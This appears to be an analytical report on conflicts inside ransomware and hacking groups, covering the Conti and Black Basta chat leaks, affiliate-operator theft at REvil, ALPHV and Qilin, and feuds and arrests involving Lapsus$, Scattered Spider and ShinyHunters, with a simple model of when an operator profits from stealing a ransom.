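
### A gang already short of money

Conti was in trouble before its chats were leaked. Employees had been reporting problems with their wages since January. On 21 February, six days before the first release, a manager called Frances told staff that the boss had apparently gone into hiding because the group was getting too much outside attention. The manager said the emergency reserve had not covered the last wages, asked everyone to take two or three months off, and promised to pay them eventually.

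Rapid7 reported that Conti's main bitcoin address held more than $2 billion, which is hard to believe because it is about eleven times what Chainalysis estimated the gang extorted in all of 2021. A simpler explanation for the missing wages is that Stern, who controlled most of the spending and paid many people himself, had disappeared.

The attacks continued, however. Conti published nearly two dozen new posts about victims on its leak site in the weeks after Frances's message. Affiliates and some of the hacking teams probably kept working while salaried staff were on leave.

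After the leak, Conti members wiped servers and moved to other chat systems. Rapid7 saw the gang start to take down its exposed servers on 2 March, and by 9 March its operations looked normal again. Danylo said that an FBI agent had asked him to stop publishing, and an American law enforcement official told CNN that the release was reckless because it alerted the gang to Danylo's presence. But John Fokker, a former cybercrime investigator with the Dutch police, expected the data to help prosecutors write indictments.

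Rapid7 called predictions of Conti's end overstated, and Check Point Research thought the gang was too big to fail. Many of its members stayed active, but not as Conti. The gang fell apart later in 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *Ransomware*, an investigation into Tramp. Black Basta had appeared by April of that year.

How much the leak contributed is uncertain. *Black Basta exposed*, by the threat intelligence company Intel 471, argues that affiliates lost confidence in Conti because of the security failure behind the leak. But in a later conversation at Black Basta, former Conti members said that sanctions had prevented victims from paying, because a payment would have supported an enemy country. The American and British governments did not sanction named members of the Trickbot group, which overlapped with Conti, until February 2023, so in 2022 victims may mostly have been afraid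 of breaking the law. If so, the gang's declaration of support for Russia would have damaged its income even without the leak.

### Black Basta's year of messages

On 11 February 2025, someone using the new handle ExploitWhispers released Black Basta's chats through a file-sharing site and a Telegram channel called "Basta Whisper". Few people noticed until 20 February, when the security company Prodaft drew attention to them. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) gives the total as 196,045 messages dated from 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024. According to Intel 471, they came from 80 chatrooms on Matrix, an open-source messaging system. Analysts generally consider them genuine, though Flare could not entirely rule out manipulation.

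Black Basta was smaller than Conti at its height but similar in character. It had received more than $100 million in ransoms by November 2023. Tramp, who used the name GG in these chats, ran at least two offices in or near Moscow. Employees there asked his permission to leave their computers for a few minutes, and he circulated a weekly canteen menu. Members used ChatGPT to write fraudulent letters and to rewrite malware in another programming language.

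Flare distinguished staff from partners by their usernames. Tramp issued accounts in a standard format to the people he managed directly. The partners had their own servers and teams, and many had worked with him in earlier operations. They were more independent, which sometimes led to friction with the core staff.

The gang was under pressure well before the release. In May 2024 it attacked Ascension, a large American hospital operator. Tinker warned that if a patient died, governments would treat the attack as terrorism, and he wrote that he did not want to go to hell over a child with a heart defect. The gang gave Ascension the decryption key for free, although it apparently didn't work properly. Tramp expected the FBI to respond and asked his team to suggest five new names for the gang.

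In June, Armenian police arrested a man whom several investigations identify as Tramp, then released him after a court missed a deadline. In September, Tramp's system administrator, known as YY, reported that masked police had raided his home and detained him. The leaked messages end 12 days later.

Black Basta was almost inactive by early 2025. It last posted about a victim on 11 January, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*. Prodaft blamed the decline on internal conflicts centred on Tramp and said that several key members had left for other gangs. A Prodaft researcher described an administrator called Lapa as overworked, underpaid and verbally abused, while YY was paid better. Some operators had also taken ransoms without supplying working decryption tools.

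Other analysts saw a more capable organisation in the same messages. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings* (2025) describes an October 2023 attack in which the gang took only two days to enter a Brazilian company's network, steal its data and deploy ransomware. The two accounts are compatible because the collapse Prodaft described happened mostly after the logs end.

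### Did Black Basta attack Russian banks?

ExploitWhispers wrote that they leaked the chats because Black Basta had crossed a line by attacking Russian banks. Russian-speaking criminals have an informal rule against attacking domestic targets, and a gang that breaks it could endanger the safe haven they all depend on.

Some evidence supports the accusation. Prodaft's researcher said the gang had tried to break into Russian banks by guessing passwords, and that this led Cortes, an important partner linked to the Qakbot malware, to distance himself. Another analyst found 533 Russian internet addresses in the logs, more than for Germany or Britain. In October 2023 the gang went ahead with an attack on a South Korean maker of car parts even though many of the affected computers allegedly belonged to its Russian office. In March 2024 Tinker warned Tramp that the FSB, Russia's security service,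 was looking for him over attacks on "friendly countries".

None of this is conclusive. An internet address can appear in a chat for many reasons, and the South Korean company was not a bank. Tinker had heard about the FSB's interest from someone else, and Tramp replied that the gang sometimes probed Chinese networks but never locked anything there. Trellix searched the messages and found no evidence of attacks on Russian banks, and it knew of no such incident in recent months. Intel 471 could not confirm the claim either.

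However, the logs stop in September 2024, more than four months before the release, so they could not include any attack on a bank that winter. The accusation remains unproved, and a leaker with another motive could have invented or exaggerated it to win sympathy from other Russian criminals.

The leaker, ExploitWhispers, also accused Tramp of putting his own profits ahead of the group's unity, and some members of cheating victims who had paid. These complaints read more like the resentments of a colleague or partner than a defence of Russian banks.

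### Who is ExploitWhispers?

Keegan Keplinger, a researcher at the security company SpyCloud, thinks ExploitWhispers may have belonged to one of the partner teams with access to the chat. He points to the leaker's vengeful tone and detailed knowledge. Trellix says the leaker could be an affiliate, a security researcher or a competitor, and The Record adds the possibility of a covert police operation. The leaker used a feminine form in Russian, which might reflect their gender or be a disguise.

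The case that an insider leaked Black Basta's chats is weaker than it looks. Rapid7 inferred from the amount of material that Conti's leaker was an insider, which was wrong if Danylo's account is right. An outsider who reads a gang's messages for a year will know its quarrels as well as a member does. The leaked files also include private conversations between Tramp and a programmer called Chuck, which most partners should not have been able to see.

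The date the messages stop may be a better clue. Flare reports that Tramp decided to move the gang to a new chat server in September 2024. Someone who lost access then would have been left with an archive much like the published one. That person could have been a partner whom Tramp did not invite to the new server, or equally a hacker or police officer who had been reading the old one.

At least one other person was informing on Tramp at about the same time. In December 2024, a man who said he used to work with Tramp approached reporters at the French site LeMagIT and the German magazine Der Spiegel, named Tramp and gave them private chats from 2022. Computer Weekly, LeMagIT's sister publication, found no sign that this man was ExploitWhispers. If he did work with Tramp, he is a clearer example of an insider turning on Black Basta than the anonymous leaker.

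The same uncertainty surrounded a 2025 release about Conti, in which someone called GangExposed published names, photographs and videos of people linked to the gang. He described himself as an independent investigator with no background in IT, according to dev.ua. Analysts quoted in TechNadu's *Notorious Conti and Trickbot Ransomware Operators Exposed in Massive Data Leak* guessed from the level of detail that he was a former member or a disgruntled insider.

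### One archive for the whole group

Managers at Conti and Black Basta had to assign tasks, approve expenses and pay people, many of whom they never met. They did much of this in writing, on chat servers that the gangs ran themselves. Conti's Jabber server had 463 accounts, and Black Basta gave outside teams access to its rooms. Anyone who got into such a server could copy months or years of conversations. The size of a leak is therefore not evidence of how many people turned against the group, because a single person, even an outsider, could have copied everything.

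Neither leaker claimed to be owed money. Danylo was angry about the war, and ExploitWhispers claimed to be angry about a broken rule but also complained about Tramp's greed. Higher wages would not have stopped Danylo, who said he was never on the payroll. Many people on the payroll did resent their pay, but those whose complaints survive in the chats mostly grumbled, asked for money or left.

Both gangs were also failing when their messages were leaked. This may have been a coincidence at Conti, since the invasion determined when Danylo acted. The quarrels at Black Basta could well have led to the leak, but they had driven away key members and nearly stopped the gang's attacks before most people had heard of ExploitWhispers.

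## Pay disputes and theft between ransomware partners

When Conti or Black Basta failed to pay its staff on time, most staff lost a few weeks' wages. An affiliate can lose more, because he may have to trust a ransomware operator with his share of a single ransom worth millions. The operator also has to trust the affiliate, because the operator can't see everything the affiliate does inside a victim's network.

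### Who can cheat whom

An affiliate depends first on the operator's software. In September 2020 an affiliate called Wexford filed a claim against LockBit on a Russian-language forum, saying that he had worked for months without one victim paying. Analyst1's *Ransomware Diaries*, by a researcher who spent months undercover among ransomware criminals, attributes this to a bug in LockBit's program, which added ".lockbit" to file names on networked computers without encrypting the files. Victims could recover a file by renaming it. LockBit told Wexford that he should have tested the program himself. Other affiliates then understood why their victims had stopped replying. The bug was probably due to carelessness, since LockBit lost its commissions too, but the affiliates had done most of the wasted work.

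Once ransomware has locked a victim's files, anyone who has the decryption key can sell it. An operator who controls the keys and the negotiation site can make a private deal with the victim and tell the affiliate that the victim refused to pay. Affiliates can also sell keys privately. In August 2026 a group called Ransom Busters offered victims keys for $20,000 to $60,000, claiming to have hacked the ransomware gangs' systems. TechRadar's *Scammers pose as ransomware recovery agents* reports that researchers suspected the sellers were the same affiliates who had carried out the attacks. If so, the operators probably got nothing from those sales.

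If a ransom goes to the operator first, he can keep the affiliate's share. Qilin reversed this order. Its operator said in 2023 that ransoms went to the affiliate's wallet and that the affiliate then sent the operator his share, according to Thomas in *The Evolution of Qilin RaaS*. This protects affiliates from the simplest kind of theft but lets them keep the operator's money. The affiliate may also owe part of his share to teammates and to the broker who sold him access, and they have even less control over the payment.

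Even after everyone has been paid, anyone who kept a copy of the stolen data can demand a second ransom, and the victim can't check whether every copy has been deleted. A British police official said that LockBit never deleted data after receiving a ransom, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

### Two leaks and their uncertain motives

On 5 August 2021 someone posted Conti's training documents on the XSS forum, according to Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents*. The archive had a Russian title meaning roughly "Manuals for hard workers and software". It contained 37 text files of instructions for breaking into company networks, according to The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals*. The leaker also published the addresses of servers that Conti's hackers used to control victims' computers.

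Cisco Talos, a security research group that translated the manual, identified the leaker as m1Geelka, apparently a young, low-level member living in Ukraine. At first m1Geelka claimed that Conti had not paid them and that they wanted revenge. Later they denied seeking revenge, said they had wanted to understand Conti better, and claimed to have held back more private material out of respect for its coders. They had good reason to soften their story, since they had just angered a powerful gang.

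The dispute between m1Geelka and Conti looks more like one between a badly paid worker and an employer than a quarrel over a stolen ransom. News reports called m1Geelka an affiliate, which suggests a partner with a share of ransoms. But m1Geelka posted that a Conti hacker was paid about $1,500 a month, which is within the range that Conti paid most of its salaried staff. Other criminals commented that this was low and that a legal job would pay better.

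The leak did limited damage. The Record noted that researchers already knew most of the techniques, though the manual helped defenders recognise Conti's attacks. The gang was still operating when its chats leaked six months later.

LockBit suffered a more serious loss in September 2022, when its builder appeared online. The builder produced customised copies of the ransomware and the tools to decrypt files, so anyone who had it could carry out attacks without paying LockBit a commission. A Twitter user called Ali Qushji said his team had hacked LockBit's servers and found it there, but LockBit blamed an insider. The Record's *Experts fear LockBit spread after ransomware builder leaked* described this person as a disgruntled affiliate, while Paganini's *A disgruntled developer is the alleged source of the leak* (2022) described a developer. Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With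 a New Version* later also attributed the leak to a developer.

A grievance over pay is a plausible motive for leaking the LockBit 3.0 builder, but the public evidence doesn't prove that anyone acted on one. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, said that large programmes are notorious for paying developers and support staff poorly. *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* (Paganini, 2023) reports that at least two Twitter accounts published the builder, and that researchers at the security company Kaspersky found slight differences between the two versions. One person could have run both accounts, or two people could have had copies.

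A LockBit representative dismissed the leak, saying that an affiliate programme depends mostly on its reputation because few victims will pay an unknown attacker. He was partly right, since LockBit kept growing even though other groups used the builder. Researchers had linked about 1,000 attacks to LockBit when the builder leaked, and the group had more than 2,000 victims by the time police seized its site in February 2024.

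### REvil's second chat

REvil, which had deposited $1 million with a forum to reassure recruits, promised affiliates 70 per cent of each ransom. On 20 September 2021 a member of the Exploit forum published evidence of a backdoor in REvil's ransomware, according to Flashpoint's *REvil’s “Cryptobackdoor” Con*. The backdoor let REvil's leaders decrypt a victim's files without the affiliate who had carried out the attack.

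Yelisey Boguslavskiy of the security company Advanced Intelligence told Threatpost how the leaders could have used it. They would open a second chat with the victim, identical to the affiliate's. In the first chat, one of them would pose as the victim and say that the company had decided not to pay. The affiliate would give up, and the leaders would keep negotiating in the second chat, collect the whole ransom and unlock the files themselves. On a $1 million ransom, this would raise their income from $300,000 to $1 million.

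Advanced Intelligence already knew about the double chats, but Boguslavskiy said the company had no direct evidence that the leaders had used them in this way. He thought only someone within the leadership could have supplied such evidence. A master key could also have had a more ordinary use, such as helping a paying victim whose decryption tool had failed, but that wouldn't explain a double chat.

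Months earlier, in May 2021, a forum member called Signature had described the same trick in a $7 million claim against REvil on Exploit, alleging that negotiations had ended abruptly because an operator was impersonating the victim. After the backdoor became public, Signature started a new thread saying the backdoor supported the claim. LockBit's representative added that many REvil affiliates had similar suspicions, though he was a competitor who could hope to recruit them.

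Few members expected a forum to settle the matter. One compared bringing a case against REvil to "arbitrat[ing] against Stalin", and another pointed out that the forums' bans on ransomware might rule out a hearing. Someone else predicted that REvil would do well whatever happened to its reputation. Even so, whoever restarted REvil after its servers went offline that July removed the backdoor, perhaps to win back affiliates. Boguslavskiy thought the new operator also wanted to stop former members and security companies from using the old key.

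### ALPHV disappears with $22 million

REvil's alleged method depended on affiliates not finding out. ALPHV, also called BlackCat, seems to have accepted that its affiliates would know.

In February 2024, an ALPHV attack on Change Healthcare, a large American healthcare company, disrupted prescription drug deliveries across the country. On 1 March, about 350 bitcoin, worth $22.7 million, arrived in a wallet that researchers had linked to earlier ALPHV operations, according to CyberScoop's *Ransomware group behind Change Healthcare attack goes dark*. The chief executive of UnitedHealth, Change's parent company, later confirmed to Congress that the company had paid $22 million in bitcoin, Healthcare Finance News reported.

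On 3 March an affiliate called Notchy complained on RAMP, an exclusive Russian-language ransomware forum. He said ALPHV had taken the payment, suspended his account and kept putting him off. He also said he still had the four terabytes of data the company had paid to protect.

Two days later, ALPHV's representative conceded much of this. He wrote that the gang had known about the problem and told the affiliate to wait, but had now decided to close. He blamed "the feds" and said that the gang had found a buyer for its source code. ALPHV's site displayed a fake FBI seizure notice, and researchers saw that someone had copied the image from the FBI's real seizure the previous December. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft concluded that the leaders were withholding commissions from many affiliates at once.

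There is good evidence that the ransom was paid and that ALPHV didn't pay Notchy, but the amount it owed him is less certain. Krebs on Security reported that ALPHV's affiliates earned 60 to 90 per cent, which would have given him between $13.2 million and $19.8 million. The money left the wallet in seven equal parts, which doesn't match any usual division between operator and affiliate, but nobody has shown who owned the seven accounts that received it.

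### When stealing one ransom pays

One payment can be large enough that an operator might destroy a profitable brand to keep it. If Notchy's share of the $22 million was 80 per cent, the operator would gain $17.6 million by keeping it but lose all future commissions under the brand. An 80 per cent share is still common, and a newer programme called Dark Project also offers it (Abdullahi, 2026, *Dark Project Ransomware Offers Hackers 80% Cut*).

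If honest commissions brought in $2 million a month (an illustrative figure, not an estimate of ALPHV's income), the theft would be worth 17.6 ÷ 2 = 8.8 months of commissions. The operator would therefore expect to make more money by stealing if it thought the programme would earn for fewer than 8.8 more months.

That can be converted into a risk of closure. Let *p* be the chance, the same every month, that the programme closes before it earns that month's commission. The expected number of further months of income is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which equals 8.8 when *p* is about 10 per cent. At any higher risk, the operator does better by stealing. At 10 per cent, a programme has slightly more than a one in four chance of lasting a year. The FBI had raided ALPHV less than three months before the theft, so its leaders could easily have thought their chances were worse.

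Whether an operator gains from the theft depends heavily on his assumed income. LockBit took an estimated $120 million in ransoms between September 2019 and February 2024. If its operator kept 20 per cent, he earned about $450,000 a month on average. ALPHV may have earned more, but an operator with LockBit's average income would gain from the theft even if the risk of closure were low.

| Case | Monthly commission | Amount stolen | Equivalent months | Theft pays above this monthly risk |
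|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed income, affiliates get 80% | $2 million | $17.6 million | 8.8 | 10% |
| Same ransoms, affiliates get 90% | $1 million | $19.8 million | 19.8 | 5% |
| LockBit's estimated average, affiliates get 80% | $0.45 million | $17.6 million | 39 | 2.5% |

ALPHV raised some affiliates' shares to as much as 90 per cent after the FBI raid. A higher share helps attract affiliates, but it also increases the amount the operator can steal from them and reduces the income it gives up by closing. Affiliates therefore have most reason to distrust a generous offer when the programme is already in trouble.

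The model leaves out that an operator can withhold many affiliates' shares at once, sell his source code and start again under another name, which makes theft more attractive. But a cheated partner may know enough to expose him, and his next programme may struggle to recruit if people recognise him. He could also stay honest for now and steal a larger ransom later. The calculation also assumes that affiliates find out about the theft. If REvil's leaders did steal through a second chat, they could keep the money and the brand as long as nobody noticed.

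### Did The Gentlemen's founder leave Qilin over money?

The founder of The Gentlemen, known as hastalamuerte, did accuse Qilin of costing him $48,000. But he was probably planning to leave anyway.

A man who said he was a Qilin affiliate filed a claim for $48,000 on RAMP on 22 July 2025, according to the security company Group-IB. He said he had attacked 14 targets in six weeks and had demanded $500,000 from one of them. Qilin's support staff told him that a recovery firm, which negotiates for victims, had contacted them outside the normal system and offered $60,000. He and the staff agreed to ask for $200,000. Then the chat with the firm allegedly disappeared. The amount he claimed is 80 per cent of the firm's offer.

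Qilin has ransoms sent to the affiliate's wallet first, but this does not protect the affiliate if Qilin's staff can negotiate elsewhere and have the money sent to another address. Hastalamuerte complained of this but did not prove it, and the firm may have walked away. Other former affiliates, including Devman, made similar accusations.

Group-IB doubts that the dispute caused hastalamuerte's departure. A copy of The Gentlemen's ransomware, already containing the address of the group's leak site, reached a public malware database on 17 July, five days before the claim. When someone asked hastalamuerte why he had waited 20 days to complain, he answered that he had been busy writing his own ransomware "so that chats wouldn’t get lost later".

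The 20 days complicate Group-IB's argument because they put the lost deal at about 2 July, before the earliest known copy of the new ransomware, so the quarrel could have come first. But two weeks is very little time to build ransomware, a leak site and their servers, so he had probably started earlier. His public complaint also damaged a programme he was about to compete with.

Others soon joined the dispute. On 31 July someone called Nova, associated with another ransomware group, published login details for Qilin's affiliate panel, according to Dissent (2025), in *Qilin Ransomware Affiliate Panel Login Credentials Exposed Online*. Hastalamuerte later offered affiliates 90 per cent. Krebs (2026), in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’*, quotes Check Point researchers as saying that the offer was drawing experienced people away from competing programmes.

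### Azazel runs his own leak site

About a year later, The Gentlemen had a disloyal affiliate of its own. In October 2026 the security company CloudSEK described a Russian speaker called Azazel who had used the group's tools against more than two dozen organisations in six countries. He published their data on his own site, Leakned, and collected money outside The Gentlemen's programme, according to *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026).

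IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026) reports that none of the victims the affiliate attacked with those tools appeared on the gang's leak site. Researchers found the operation because one of his servers let anyone on the internet list its files. One data theft was still in progress while they watched.

A separate leak site alone does not prove betrayal. Devman openly advertised his own site while working with Qilin and named both brands in a post about a victim. Azazel also used The Gentlemen's negotiation channels, according to *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* (Woollacott, 2026). It isn't clear how he would have hidden payments from an operator who could see them. CloudSEK's conclusion is still the most likely, because Azazel kept so many victims off the gang's site.

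His motive is harder to explain. The Gentlemen took only 10 per cent of a ransom, so working alone would have saved him $19,000 on a ransom of $190,000, the amount the group received in one negotiation. But its affiliates often shared the other 90 per cent with teammates, and alone he could have kept the whole ransom. He also kept control of the data, and his servers included a 22-terabyte store that CloudSEK believed he had built to keep stolen material across several campaigns.

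### Complaining, leaving or leaking

A forum complaint makes most sense when the complainant has good records and the opponent has a deposit or reputation to lose. Signature and hastalamuerte both claimed specific sums that an arbitrator could in principle have awarded. Since XSS and Exploit banned ransomware programmes in 2021, fewer forums have been willing to hear such claims. As Notchy's case shows, a complaint is also nearly useless once the operator has decided to close.

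Leaving is usually easier for someone with valuable skills. An affiliate who can break into companies doesn't need to win a dispute over $48,000 if another programme will accept him the same week. Thomas notes that Microsoft linked one group of affiliates, FIN12, to six programmes, including Ryuk, Conti, ALPHV and Qilin's predecessor.

A leak makes less financial sense because it recovers no money and may provoke retaliation. It is more tempting for someone who has access to valuable files but no share of a ransom to claim. M1Geelka fits this description, and so would a salaried LockBit developer. But two cases, one with a disputed source, are too few to establish a pattern, and in 2021 The Record called such leaks extremely rare.

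Most disputes probably never become public. An affiliate who complains has to describe a crime where police can read about it and admit to other criminals that someone cheated him. He may also warn future victims against paying, as Notchy did by announcing that a $22 million payment had not secured the data. A quiet settlement is better for both sides. Some affiliates may never learn that they lost money, since a victim who pays in a second chat looks to them just like one who refuses to pay. Access brokers also moved their sales off public forums during 2026, according to *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026), so their disputes are now less likely to appear there.

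Most honest payments also go unseen, so nobody can calculate how often partners cheat. But Gray and colleagues found that some of Conti's ransoms were split immediately and exactly, which suggests that at least those affiliates received their shares without having to ask.

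## Feuds and arrests among young hacking groups

The best-known quarrels around the hacking groups Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters have been about credit, insults and who controls a name, whereas ransomware affiliates usually fall out with operators over their share of a ransom. These two groups and Scattered Spider are much more loosely organized than Conti or Black Basta, and many of their members live where police can arrest them.

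Lapsus$ emerged in 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) describes it as a loosely organised collective that included teenagers and was accused of attacking Microsoft and Nvidia. Scattered Spider is the name security companies gave to a changing set of young hackers, mostly in Britain and the United States, who often got into companies by phoning the help desk and pretending to be employees. ShinyHunters has stolen data and extorted its owners since 2020. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Key ShinyHunters hacker detained in Jordan, is cooperating*, experts believe its members are also mainly young English speakers.

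None of the three groups is known to have paid regular wages. Conti's programmers depended on the group for their pay, which gave them a reason to keep quiet even when they hated a colleague, but a teenager who has fallen out with his friends in a chat channel often has no such reason.

### Hacking for an audience

Private Lapsus$ chats from the week before police arrested the group's most active members in March 2022 are some of the best evidence that status matters. KrebsOnSecurity's *Leaked Chats Show LAPSUS$ Stole T-Mobile Source Code* (2022) found that the group's teenage leader was obsessed with stealing and leaking large companies' source code and had little interest in the ransoms the group was known for demanding. The group broke into T-Mobile several times that month to steal source code. Lanterman (2023), discussing the US government's review of the group, writes that its apparent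 motives ranged from political ideology to showing off.

A thief who wants admiration produces evidence against himself, because he has to connect the crime to his handle and prove that he did it, usually with something only the attacker could have. A thief who only wants money can stay silent once the victim has paid.

Status is harder to separate from money at ShinyHunters. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI has linked the group to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in payments. In September 2026, ShinyHunters said it had stolen data about almost every FBI agent and gave the bureau a week to withdraw an advisory that accused the group of "exaggerated claims of access".

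This looks like wounded pride, and the advisory was also bad for business, since victims have less reason to pay a group known for inventing break-ins. ShinyHunters later called the hack a marketing campaign and said it had never meant to publish the data (Arghire, 2026, *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*). By then police had announced the arrest of a suspected leader, so the group may also have been looking for a way to back down.

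### The owner of Doxbin gets doxxed

Doxbin is a site where people publish the names, addresses and other private details of their targets. Two people using the handles kt and Brenton founded it in 2018. It had 300,000 users and more than 165,000 published files on individuals, according to slides from a 2024 talk at the Black Hat security conference.

The leader of Lapsus$, who went by "white" and "breachbase", bought Doxbin for $75,000, according to Cyble's *Sensitive Information Exposed Through Doxbin Data Leak* (2022). After two or three months he sold it back to kt and Brenton, and also leaked its data. TechPlugged's *According to reports, a kid is the brains behind the Lapsus$ hacking*, which relays reporting by the journalist Brian Krebs, says he ran the site badly and had to give it up.

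Doxbin's users then published his identity and videos allegedly filmed outside his home in Britain. The Black Hat slides attribute the doxxing to Ego, a member of a five-person gang called ViLE that also included Kt, the site's co-founder. If the slides are right, an associate of one of the people he had just embarrassed took revenge on him.

In March 2022 British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in an investigation of the group. The doxxing may not have led to the arrests. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security company Unit 221B, told the BBC that month that her team had known his name since mid-2021, before anyone doxxed him.

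### Hacking on bail

Arion Kurtaj, from Oxford, had been arrested and was on bail over intrusions at Nvidia and the British telecoms companies BT and EE when he broke into Rockstar Games, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* series. *The CSRB Lapsus$ Report and Arion Kurtaj's Methods Against Rockstar*, an anonymous compilation that cites the BBC, says that he was under police protection at the time and that police had taken his main laptop. He broke into Rockstar using a hotel television, an Amazon Fire TV Stick and a smartphone.

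He then leaked clips of the company's unreleased game. The leak is hard to explain as an attempt to make money, because it gave away some of the material he could have threatened to publish. It also drew worldwide attention to him when he was already facing prosecution.

In August 2023 a court found that Kurtaj, then 18, had been a member of Lapsus$ and had leaked the clips in breach of his bail, as Lanterman recounts. The jury decided only whether he had carried out the acts, because doctors had judged him unfit to stand trial. That December a judge ordered him detained indefinitely in a secure hospital. His case is therefore a poor guide to how most young hackers weigh the risk of prison.

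The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents, also examined the group. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) covers attacks on dozens of companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022, according to ExecutiveBiz. The board's chair said that loosely organised hackers, some of them teenagers, had consistently broken into the best-defended companies in the world. Members of such a group can evidently be skilled attackers and still protect themselves poorly. The board recommended technical defences and efforts to steer young people away from cybercrime.

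### Scattered Spider and a shared name

American courts have treated members of Scattered Spider more severely. In August 2025 a federal judge in Florida sentenced Noah Urban, aged 20, to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay about $13 million to victims. The following month British police arrested two teenagers over an attack on London's transport authority. The US Justice Department accused one of them of taking part in about 120 break-ins whose victims paid at least $115 million.

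By then some hackers were using the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which combined the names of all three groups. In November Krebs traced one of its key figures, known as Rey, to a 16-year-old living in Amman, Jordan. When Krebs contacted the boy's father, Rey himself replied and claimed he was already in touch with European police, according to Greig (2026), in *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*.

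Rey could have been lying to make Krebs hold back the story. If he was telling the truth, someone near the centre of the group was talking to police roughly ten months before his reported arrest, while the attacks went on.

It isn't clear what counts as membership in these groups. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* (Marchive, 2026) describes Rey as a former member of the ransomware group Hellcat who led people trying to claim the ShinyHunters brand. Others call him a member of ShinyHunters. Outsiders have no payroll or list of accounts like the ones in Conti's leaked files, so they have little evidence to settle who belongs, and the members themselves may disagree.

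### ShinyHunters breaks into Clop

On 18 September 2026, someone defaced the leak site of Clop (also written Cl0p), a Russian-speaking extortion gang. *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the new page carried a message that ShinyHunters had hacked the site, above a Pokémon drawn in text characters. ShinyHunters claimed to have taken private keys, login records and the internet addresses of Clop members who had connected to the service. Those addresses could help identify the members.

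ShinyHunters and Clop had been quarrelling since 2025 over an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their operations, and Oracle did not yet know about it. A Google analyst estimated that Clop had used the exploit to steal data from more than 100 companies. ShinyHunters said that it had found the flaw first and that Clop had stolen the exploit.

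According to ShinyHunters' account in Reuters' *Dark web feud erupts as notorious group claims rival site hijack* (2026), Clop then threatened to reveal the identities of several ShinyHunters members, and ShinyHunters threatened to reveal how Clop worked internally. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Cybercrime civil war brewing?*, adds that Clop had threatened violence. After the break-in, ShinyHunters demanded a public apology and an eight-figure payment with interest, according to Waqas (2026), in *Clop Ransomware Responds to ShinyHunters Amid Eight-Figure Demands*.

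The demand for an apology is strange if the dispute was only about money. But the account comes almost entirely from one side, and Reuters could not establish whether it was true. Two security researchers thought the clash was genuine. One of them, Joe Roosen of SpyCloud, said he had never seen one criminal group take on another so openly. This feud is therefore probably not typical.

If Clop's members live in a safe haven such as Russia, ShinyHunters had more to lose if the groups exposed each other's members, because exposure would be more dangerous for a hacker in Amsterdam or Amman. ShinyHunters also had a reason to keep Clop's records private for a while, since Clop would have little reason to pay once they were public.

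### Two arrests in two weeks

Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspected member of ShinyHunters in Amsterdam on 15 September, three days before the group attacked Clop, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). The police announced the arrest on 29 September, which Lynch's *Dutch National Police arrest member of group that claimed to have hacked FBI* gives as the date of the arrest itself. If the police's date of 15 September is right, ShinyHunters attacked Clop and claimed to have hacked the FBI after the arrest.

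Pepijn van der Stap was arrested over suspected links to the hacking group ShinyHunters. He had received a four-year sentence in 2023 for hacking, extortion and money laundering. He had worked for a security company and volunteered as a researcher of software flaws while leaking data stolen from clients and other companies, according to *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group* (Gore-Langton, 2026). He left prison in 2026. The FBI's director called him an alleged leader of ShinyHunters, while Dutch police said only that they suspected him of playing a role.

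Jordan detained Rey on 28 or 29 September. The National's *Jordan says suspected ShinyHunters hacker arrested after FBI data theft claim* (2026) reported a few days later that Jordan had confirmed the arrest. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that he was helping investigators find the others, and one said he was taking the investigators through his devices and messages. ShinyHunters' site disappeared on 30 September. In an email to Reuters, the group's representatives agreed that their latest message meant "ShinyHunters backing down completely".

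Greig notes that Krebs reported that van der Stap and Rey had been fighting for control of the operation. No public evidence shows that either gave the other up, though a feud could have contributed to both men's downfall. Police already had van der Stap in custody when ShinyHunters claimed to have hacked the FBI, and that claim would have made Rey a priority even without a feud.

### From a boast to an arrest

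The quarrel over Doxbin suggests one way that seeking status can end in arrest. A hacker boasts under his handle, and people around him save what he writes in case it is useful in a later argument. Then he offends one of them, who publishes his name. Police can use the name as a new lead or to check what they already suspect.

Each step is plausible on its own, but the last has the least evidence behind it, because police seldom explain how they first identified a suspect. In the Lapsus$ case, a security company had the leader's name before his rivals published it. Krebs also named Rey about ten months before Rey was detained, and Rey claimed that police already knew about him at that point. Public exposure may do more to pressure police to act than to give them new information. It can also warn the suspect, who then has time to destroy evidence.

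Open chat channels speed up the earlier steps. Someone had to get into Conti's server to copy its conversations, but anyone reading a Telegram channel can save everything in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 2 per cent chance of passing on something damaging in a given year. With 20 readers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and with 100 readers it is about 87 per cent. Most readers of a large channel know nothing that could identify anyone, but a hacker who wants fame needs many readers and can't check them all.

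Turnover makes exposure more likely because former members keep their old screenshots and may remember someone's first name, accent or complaint about school. They may also join a rival group that wants this information.

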